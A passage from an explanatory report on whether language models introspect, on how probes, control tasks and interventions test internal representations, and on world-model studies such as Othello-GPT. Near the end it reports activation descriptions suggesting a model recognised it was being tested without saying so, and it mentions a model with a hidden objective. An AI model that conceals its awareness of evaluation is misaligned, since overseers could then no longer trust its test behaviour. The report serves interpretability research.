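The argument is stronger against the claim that a model understands every concept by activating a feature for it, because one could then ask how the model understands the feature. It does not refute the weaker claim that directions are the main format networks compute in. The hope for a complete catalogue of features has lost support in recent years, though researchers still use lists of features to explore and debug models. If a model's liking for risk is tacit, scanning for a representation of "I take risks" will not find it, but the model could still discover the tendency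 by trying out a choice.

### Repeating a description

A model can also make a speaker's words and actions agree without examining its own values, by relying on what it knows about the speaker. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* illustrates this with Spider-Man. In one dialogue, a reporter asks him whether justice or self-indulgence is the more important virtue. In another, the Green Goblin invites him to help rule the town. A model that continues both dialogues will probably have him choose justice in the first and refuse the offer in the second.

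In a chat, the model writes the lines of a character called the assistant. It may have learned from its training text that AI assistants are careful with money. If it relies on that description, it will answer "No, I wouldn't take the gamble." That answer might have been true before the fine-tuning, but it is now false.

Fine-tuning might also change the description to something like "the assistant likes risks". The model could then use it both to choose bets and to answer questions about them, so it would correctly say "yes" when asked whether it likes risks. According to the essay, this explains why models trained to take risks describe themselves as risk-taking at least as plausibly as introspection does.

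However, such a description might itself be a kind of self-model. If it guides the assistant's choices and applies only to the assistant, it meets much of what the explicit view requires. The essay mentions that the model may instead have learned "everyone likes risks". This would produce the same answer about the gamble, but it would not be a self-model, because the model would give the same answer about a stranger. Asking the model about other people or other models could therefore help distinguish the two.

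A description drawn from human writing can be badly wrong about a machine. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. They allow that "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might loosely correspond to activity inside the model, but they think by far the most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating human reports.

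Researchers at Anthropic compared one such report with the computation it was meant to describe. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, influenced one another and the output. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

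Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. The same explanation would have been a good account of how a schoolchild added the numbers. The tracing method found a way the model could reach 95 without carrying, but it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it cannot rule out that something like carrying also took place.

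A description learned from people will be right about the model's methods when the model happens to work as people do. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of. The true and false accounts can sound equally convincing.

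### Interpreting one's own behaviour

A model could also interpret itself as it would interpret anyone else. Carruthers argues that people know their own thoughts this way. Nichols and Stich object that people can report their thoughts while sitting still, when they have no behavior to interpret. Carruthers can answer that they still have inner speech and mental images to interpret. The closest equivalent in a language model is the reasoning it writes before its answer, which developers often hide from the user.

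Suppose the conversation already contains five similar bets, and the model took the risky option in four of them. It can infer that an agent with this record will probably do so again, and answer "yes". To do this, the model represents several things explicitly, including its past choices, a generalisation about agents and the fact that it is the agent that made those choices. But it infers its liking for risk from the choices, without detecting whatever produces them. The method fails at the start of a new conversation, when there is no record, and it can mislead if the earlier bets were simply good ones.

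Comșa and Shanahan base their "lightweight" definition of introspection on accounts of this kind. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model's access to the state or mechanism does not have to be direct. In the elephant poem example, the self-report fails because there is probably no such link between the model's workings and its story about them. For a successful case, they chose sampling temperature, which has no obvious human equivalent.

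Temperature is a setting in the software that selects each token. The model gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software selects token i with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has an 88% chance of being selected at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 66% at 1.5. Unlikely tokens are therefore selected more often at higher temperatures. The model does not receive T as an input, and it cannot have learned the current value from its training data because the user can change it for each conversation.

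Comșa and Shanahan ran Gemini 1.0 Pro at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. They asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered "low" because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high" because the imagery was unconventional. The temperature affected the report through the style of the sentence. These examples illustrate the process but don't measure accuracy, and the model did not always answer correctly.

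Comșa and Shanahan also raise a difficulty for this kind of example, since any language model could continue another model's conversation as if the conversation were its own. They try to limit the problem by keeping the sentence and the judgement within one response, which they treat as the work of a single entity. But the sentence about elephants supports the same conclusion whoever wrote it.

### What an outsider could find out just as easily

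Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and a causal process links the fever to the report, but reading a thermometer is not introspection.

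Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. On their definition, introspection in AI is a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes, as long as it has this advantage. Their reason is practical, since a self-report that an outside evaluator could produce just as well does not remove the need for outside evaluators. The temperature report does not meet the definition because anyone can ask the model for a sentence and judge its style.

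They also tested whether such reports are reliable. They asked two OpenAI models and two Google models for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or neither. They ran each version three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence.

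In a second study, Song and colleagues used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared each model's judgements of its own sentences with the judgements that it and the other models made when shown the same prompts and sentences separately. No group of judgements was more accurate than chance, and the models had no advantage in judging themselves.

This is good evidence against relying on these temperature reports. It is weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because no group could do the task, so the results could hardly have shown an advantage for one of them. Temperature is also hard to introspect on. It takes effect after the model has computed its scores, so the model would have to compare the words that appeared with the ones it had expected. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that these expectations become nearly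 final only in the later layers. When the model processes the next token, it can consult them only in similarly late layers, which leaves few layers in which to use them.

The definition also applies to the gamble. An outsider can read the record of five bets as well as the model can, and can learn from the same texts that AI assistants tend to be cautious. It is less clear whether simulation counts as introspection, because that depends on whether the outsider can run the model. If so, the outsider can offer it the bet and see what it does, probably with about as much computation as asking it to predict its choice. Song and colleagues allow the outsider to prompt the model in the temperature case, and if the same is allowed here, simulation would seldom count as introspection.

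### Self-knowledge or only true sentences?

Knowledge does not require privileged access. The person with the thermometer knows that they have a fever, even though the experimenter knows it equally well. The minimal definition of self-knowledge requires that the model's true answers be more than luck. This can be tested by changing the disposition and seeing whether the answer changes too.

Suppose engineers now retrain the model to be cautious, so that the true answer about the gamble changes from "yes" to "no". A model that judges the bet by its average value would say "no", and so would one that repeats an old description of AI assistants. Both would have said "no" before the retraining too, so their answers are now true by luck. A model that simulates the choice would change its answer to "no", and one that interprets its own behaviour would do so after enough cautious choices. A model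 that uses one description for both its choices and its reports would also change its answer, provided the retraining altered that description. On the minimal definition, these last three models can have self-knowledge of their attitude to risk.

Judging the world is still a good way to know one's beliefs. If a model concludes that 36 and 59 make 95 and then writes that it believes this, the report matches whatever answer it reached. But the words "I believe" may add very little. Gordon recognised that someone could learn an ascent routine without understanding what a belief is. A model that understands its report should also be able to draw inferences from it, for example that someone who had misread one of the numbers would believe something else. As with "I take risks", the model could draw these inferences from the sentence it wrote, so the report can be meaningful even if no internal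 state represented the belief beforehand.

The strongest argument for this view is its simplicity. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that models learn mainly by predicting text written by others, in which "I" almost never refers to the model. Tracking its own activations would seldom help a model predict such text. Judging facts, making choices, portraying characters and interpreting behaviour all help, so training favours these abilities anyway. The essay accepts that a model might benefit from assessing its own uncertainty, but doubts that this requires full introspection. It also says that developers could probably train models to introspect if they tried. It is therefore reasonable to start with the simpler explanations, though they may not account for every report.

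These accounts work least well for reports about how a model reached an answer. Claude could know by transparency that it believes the sum is 95. Simulation would produce 95 again, and its knowledge of human arithmetic would lead it to say that it carried the 1. Interpreting its behaviour would not help much, because carrying the 1 and using two parallel paths give the same answer. None of these would reveal the parallel paths. If a model correctly described those paths without having read about the research, its report would be hard to explain without some access to the computation itself.

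## What a probe can and cannot show

To find out whether a model that favours risky bets has an internal state that stands for "I take risks", researchers have to examine its activations, usually with a probe. Probes are easy to train and often succeed, but they can succeed for several reasons, only some of which involve an explicit representation.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents that a sentence is about food. They label a few thousand sentences as "food" or "not food", run the model on each, and record the activations h at a chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

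z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

The probe answers "food" if z is above zero. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a probability, so a z of 0 means a 50% chance of "food" and a z of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels as well as possible, while the language model stays unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. The weights form a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations point along it, as in the earlier example of bread.

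Some information is present in the activations, but a linear probe cannot read it. Let a be 1 if a user writes in English and −1 if the user writes in French, and let b record the language of an attached document in the same way. Suppose the activations are just (a, b), and a probe has to tell whether the two languages match. It computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts a match when the score is positive. The possible scores are w₁ + w₂ + c and −w₁ − w₂ + c when the languages match, and w₁ − w₂ + c and −w₁ + w₂ + c when they differ. Each pair adds up to 2c. A perfect probe would need both scores in the first pair to be positive and neither score in the second pair to be positive. No linear probe can do this, because 2c would have to be both positive and not positive.

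Suppose a and b each represent the language of a text, with 1 for English and −1 for French. A linear probe on a and b can correctly tell whether the two languages match in at most three of the four cases. For example, the score a + b − 1 is correctly positive (1) when both languages are English and correctly negative (−1) when they differ, but it is wrongly negative (−3) when both are French.

A later layer can solve the problem by computing the product ab, which is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. It can do this without multiplying, by using units found in many networks that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If one unit receives a + b and another receives −a − b, the sum of their outputs minus 1 equals ab in all four cases. A linear probe on that layer can put all its weight on ab and make no mistakes.

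The later layer has no new information about the languages, because a and b already determined whether they matched. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that information about a feature cannot increase from one stage of a causal chain to the next, including in the chain from the eye through the brain. The information can become easier to use, which is roughly what Kirsh meant by making implicit information explicit.

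### Measuring what a state carries

Pohl and colleagues propose four dimensions for judging whether a neural response r represents a feature s. Three of them compare amounts of information. H is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits, and I is mutual information, as in Singh and colleagues' requirement.

Sensitivity is I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature s that the response r removes. Specificity is I(s; r)/H(r), the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. Invariance to another feature n is 1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s), which is high if n makes little difference to the response once s is fixed. All three range from 0 to 1.

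If the four language cases are equally likely, whether the languages match carries one bit of information, and the pair (a, b) carries two. The pair has a sensitivity of 1 to the match, because it determines whether the languages match, but a specificity of only 1/2, because only half its information is about the match. Its invariance to the user's language is 0, because when the languages match, the user's language determines which pair occurs. The single number ab has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, and once the match is known, the user's language makes no further difference to it. Pohl and colleagues describe the same trend in the brain. A sophisticated decoder can tell from early visual areas what kind of object a person is looking at, but later areas respond much more specifically to the kind of object and much less to its orientation.

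A probe's accuracy is a conservative estimate of sensitivity, because a better probe or more data might extract more information. Researchers can learn little from it about specificity or invariance, which need other tests. For example, they could test the food probe for invariance on recipes in Korean, and for specificity on cheerful sentences that don't mention food.

The fourth dimension is functionality, which means that later processes use the information. This is a causal claim, so no measure of correlation can establish it.

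### When the probe does the work

Some probes use a small neural network instead of a single direction. Such a probe could build the two units described above and compute from (a, b) whether the languages match, which would make it look as if the model had already computed this.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that researchers still use. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set and used that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

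A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real labels may have come from a greater capacity to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real labels fell by only 0.1 points.

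A similar check would suit a probe for whether a model knows the answer to a question. Suppose such a probe classifies 90% of questions correctly, with the questions drawn from 200 topics. It may have learned only that the model is good at geography and bad at medieval law. Researchers could label each topic "known" or "unknown" at random and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the new probe scored 84%, selectivity would be 6 points, and the original could be little more than a list of topics. If it scored 55%, selectivity would be 35 points, and a memorised list would be a poor explanation for the original probe's accuracy.

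Control tasks have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the random labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, so the real task requires some attention to context, whereas in the control task "love" always has the same label and a lookup table is the best solution. A probe may also do well on the control task because the activations encode each word's identity very clearly, which is a property of the model rather than a fault in the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. It therefore appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. When selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features, as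 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, but they also cannot conclude that the property is absent.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how few bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score, even if it is accurate.

Controls are most informative when researchers build them around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting their position. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the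 same position, which kept the success rate at each position but broke any other link between activations and success. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Information that nothing uses

Even a simple probe that passes every control may have found information that the model does not use. In 2019 Ritchie and colleagues raised this objection in neuroscience, where researchers often concluded that a brain region represented something, such as the orientation of a line, because they could train a decoder to extract it from recordings of that region. Ritchie and colleagues called the assumption behind this the "decoder's dictum" and argued that it was false. The decoder learns from the experimenters' labels, and it can combine signals from the whole recording in whatever way best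 predicts them. The rest of the brain may have no connections that combine the signals in that way. Experimenters can therefore decode information that may be unavailable to the rest of the brain, and a region represents information only if it makes that information available to the brain.

Pohl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who decides whether to eat an apple. One brain region registers how ripe the apple is and guides the decision, and some of its activity spills over into a neighbouring region that has no part in the decision. A decoder could read ripeness from either region.

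A well-known finding about an image-recognition network may be a similar case. In 2019 two researchers found that a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons that responded to dogs, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. One of the two, Cammarata, now thinks this was a mistake, and says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

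Researchers can test whether a model uses the direction a probe found by intervening on its activations. In ablation, they remove the direction and see what the model can no longer do. With the earlier activations h = (2, 1, 0) and the bread direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the amount of bread is 2. Subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has a component of 0 along v. If the model uses this direction, it should now do worse at tasks that involve bread and about as well as before at everything else. In steering, researchers add the direction and check whether behaviour changes as its content predicts. They have run such tests on Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, to see whether it uses a record of the board. Neuroscientists have run similar tests on monkeys. Stimulating neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the brain shifted the monkeys' reports of motion towards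 the direction those neurons respond to most strongly, and damage to that area specifically impaired the perception of motion.

Interventions can mislead too. Any large disturbance may change what a model writes, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size. Ablation may have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Steering may push activations into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case it shows only what the model could be made to do. It helps to know what a direction connects to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

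### Properties that the text gives away

A probe may also succeed because the target property correlates with something else in the input. Pohl and colleagues imagine testing for ripeness with apples that are red when ripe and green when not. A brain region that responds only to colour would appear to represent ripeness. The experimenters can find the mistake by switching to a variety that may still be green when ripe. The relevant measure is the sensitivity to ripeness that remains once colour is fixed, written I(s; r | n)/H(s | n), where s is ripeness, r is the region's response and n is colour.

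A probe can detect a confound instead of the property it is meant to detect, and for a language model that confound is often a feature of the text. For example, a probe that seems to detect whether a model knows a fact may only detect whether the question is about someone famous. Researchers can test this with an input-only baseline, a classifier trained to predict the same labels from the text alone. They can also use pairs of equally famous people in which the model knows the answer for one person but not the other.

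A baseline classifier with no access to the model matters more for some claims than for others. If the claim is that a model explicitly represents whether a film review is positive, a good baseline does not count against it, because the model may represent something that is also obvious from the text. A good baseline does count against the claim that a state is about the model itself. If the baseline predicts whether the model knows something about a person as accurately as the probe does, the probe may have found a state that represents that the person is famous. The result would not prove this, because the text determines a fixed model's activations, so even a state about the model itself could be predictable from the text.

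### States that are easy to miss

Failing to find a representation is also weak evidence that there isn't one. The main example in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about strings of binary values. One answer depended on the values in a simple, linear way, and the other in a complicated, nonlinear way. The network answered both questions perfectly, even for new strings. In the layer just before the output, the linear answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations, and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

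Many methods use variation as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the directions in which activations vary most. In this network, it showed clear clusters for the easy answer and almost nothing for the hard one. Examining individual units worked no better, because even those that encoded the hard answer tended to respond more to the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons for the bias. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of the variation. When the researchers trained a network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. The second is that a network can represent a hard feature in several ways that cannot be converted into one another. The match between a and b is a small example. The two units that received a + b and −a − b give the same output for both non-matching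 cases, so they don't preserve which text was English and which was French. A network could get the same answers with units that receive a − b and b − a, by subtracting the sum of their outputs from 1. Those units would not distinguish two English texts from two French ones, so no later calculation could turn either set of outputs into the other.

A linear probe trained on the hard question would probably have found the answer, since the network's last step was linear. Researchers are more likely to miss a representation when they don't know what to look for, or search at the wrong layer. A state for "I take risks" might account for a tiny share of a model's activations compared with the topic and language of the conversation, and still affect every bet the model makes. A search should therefore use labelled examples, cover several layers and allow for more than one form of representation.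 Even this could fail in extreme cases. Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, a technique that lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The results would be correct, but the computer's internal states would look like noise to anyone without the key.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property that researchers trained it to detect. Newer tools describe activations in words, so researchers can find content they weren't looking for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map for each layer to list the concepts active there. *LatentQA* describes a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations.

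*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method. Anthropic explains that researchers cannot directly check a description of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. They check it indirectly, using two modified copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

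Interventions suggest that the descriptions often capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a rhyme to complete whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. The second test is better evidence because the edit did not mention the word the model then produced.

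The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a source that was not in the text. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens.

In ten of sixteen evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions indicating that the model thought it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never said so in its output. These results show that an outside reader, after a great deal of training, could find signs of a test in the activations. They do not establish that the model knew it was in a test and kept quiet. To report the test, the model would need some process that leads from those activations to the right words, and we can't tell from its silence whether it lacked such a process or had one and did not use it.

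Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried a copy of the model that had not been trained to describe activations. When they gave it an activation in the place where it normally receives a word, it wrote nonsense. The model's later layers use activations all the time, but describing them is a skill the copy had to learn. The trained reader's descriptions may reflect not only the activation but also the reader's own knowledge. In one case the researchers started the reader from a model with a hidden objective, and it named a fictional study that had appeared in that model's training data but not in the data used to train the reader. They think that training brought out knowledge already in the weights.

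A complete account of how a network works would settle many of these questions, but some of the main research groups no longer give that goal priority. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand models fully by breaking them into components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more hopeful about full understanding, and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one large language model have a single main job, if positive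 and negative activity count separately. For now, claims about what a model represents rest on separate tests of particular states.

### Grades of evidence

Suppose researchers suspect that a model explicitly represents its own liking for risk. Their evidence could reach any of four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. A flexible decoder can recover the liking for risk from the activations. The information is there, but perhaps only in the way that (a, b) contains the match between two languages.

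2. A linear probe can recover it, does much better than on a suitable control, and beats a classifier that has only the text. A later layer could then read it in one step, whether or not any layer does.

3. Removing or changing the state alters the model's bets as expected, and random changes of the same size do not. The state now meets this report's definition of explicit representation, provided that it stands for the liking for risk and does not merely push the model towards the riskier option. Bets alone cannot separate those two possibilities.

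4. The same state is available for many purposes. Changing it once alters the model's bets, its description of itself, its predictions of its own choices and the warnings it attaches to advice about a pension, without separate training for each. A simple push towards risky options would not be expected to do all of this, and these are the uses that Dienes and Perner's argument for explicit knowledge leads one to expect.

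## What world-model research shows about implicit competence

A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may keep an internal record of the board, or it may only have learned which moves tend to follow which. The same uncertainty arises when a model correctly describes its own attitude to risk. Games are easier to study because researchers know exactly what a correct record would contain. A record that mirrors the states of a domain and how they change is called a world model. Researchers have looked for world models in networks trained on games, street directions and planetary orbits.

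### A network that never saw the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

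In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). The model received no rules, board or information about colours. In new games, the move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

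Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe that flexible might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

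The researchers therefore edited the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one chosen square, then ran the remaining layers. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the model's eight most probable moves and counted every wrong or missing one. Across 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in a real game, the model made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. For positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with edits and 2.59 without. Memory of similar games could hardly explain the second result, since no training game contained those positions.

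### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network did represent the board linearly, but that earlier probes had used the wrong labels. Labelling discs as "mine" (the player to move) or "yours" (the opponent) raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75% to 99.6% at the best layer.

The reason is the same as in the example of the two languages. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when the product mt is 1, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute from m and t but a linear probe cannot. The worry about flexible probes was partly right, because the network had computed whether each disc belonged to the player to move or the opponent, and the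 probe had computed the colours from that.

With the right labels, the network's record of the board was simple to edit. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73. The board record therefore counts as an explicit representation, since later layers can read it in one step and the network's moves depend on it.

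Later work has supported this result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes on Othello-GPT with a baseline that records who placed a disc on each square, and how long ago, but never flips a disc. This separates what the network has computed about captures from what could be guessed from the list of moves. The evidence for a world model was strongest in the player-relative code. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

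The researchers chose the word "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it is, so the label doesn't imply a self-model. The network predicts both players' moves, and a disc coded as "mine" becomes "yours" as soon as the turn passes. The code also couldn't separate the network's own moves from anyone else's, because a given move arrives as the same token whether the network chose it or a person typed it in. Coding discs by role is useful because the rules treat both colours alike, so the network can use one set of rules for both players.

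A chat model could have a similar direction for "whoever is speaking now", which would be active during both the user's lines and the assistant's. A self-model, by contrast, would have to keep representing the same party when someone else speaks. The player-relative code does represent the board from the point of view of whoever has to act, though, which is one feature a self-model needs.

### A board computed by many local rules

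Finding an explicit record of the board in Othello-GPT does not explain how the network produces that record. The network cannot replay the game move by move within a single prediction, as a person would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out each position from scratch, using the whole list of moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports evidence that the network tracks the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes a typical rule, which checks whether a certain number of "mine" discs lie in a certain direction before a particular "yours" disc. If so, the "mine" discs must flip. Othello has one general rule for all such cases, but the network seems to need separate rules for different squares, directions and distances. The 2024 investigators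 could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact method, but they thought it probably had not. One reader replied that a collection of local rules might be close to the best method available to a network of this design.

On this account, Othello-GPT resembles the chess program that Cummins described. It keeps a record of the board and executes rules that it does not represent. Its activations represent that "this disc is mine", but no one has shown that any state represents the rule that "trapped discs change colour". The local-rules account is therefore compatible with an explicit representation of the board, but it counts against an explicit representation of how the board changes, which is the other part of a world model.

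The network does not always seem to need its internal representation of the board either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Even then, editing the board representation changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The same correct answer may come from an explicit record, a shortcut, or both.

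*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) concludes that the Othello experiments show only that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it in prediction. Calling that representation a "world model" doesn't add evidence of any broader understanding.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model must distinguish every relevant state of a domain to always give exactly the right set of legal next moves, but a model that is almost always right may distinguish hardly any. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will name a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

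Two stricter tests examine continuations several moves long. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different states, wherever the valid continuations differ.

To try these out, they trained language models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and another from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and 97% of the routes from the first model were the shortest possible. The other results were much more uneven:

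| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction: precision / recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn and let the model continue. They also drew the street map that best fitted the routes each model produced. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. The researchers then added random mistakes to true routes at the same rate as the model's mistakes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes could not explain the model's map.

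A model trained on shortest routes would have lower recall in the distinction test even if it had a perfect map, because it has learned to avoid turns that are legal but wasteful. Its collapse after detours is harder to explain this way. The random-walk model is the most informative case because a probe could nearly always find its current position, yet half the time the model did not treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, so a probe can find a model's position even when the model's map is incoherent.

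In Othello, the model trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on a much smaller set of championship games failed both. General-purpose language models did poorly. GPT-4 (2023) solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed who sat where, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were possible. Its compression score was 0.21. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) proposes a harsher test for chess models, in which an adversary looks for legal sequences of moves that lead the model to predict an illegal one.

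### Orbits without gravity

A model might have a coherent record of a domain but use it only for the task it learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning each trained model on new tasks, using a small set of examples in which the right answer depended only on the state of the domain. A model organised around that state should use it to generalise from the examples to new cases.

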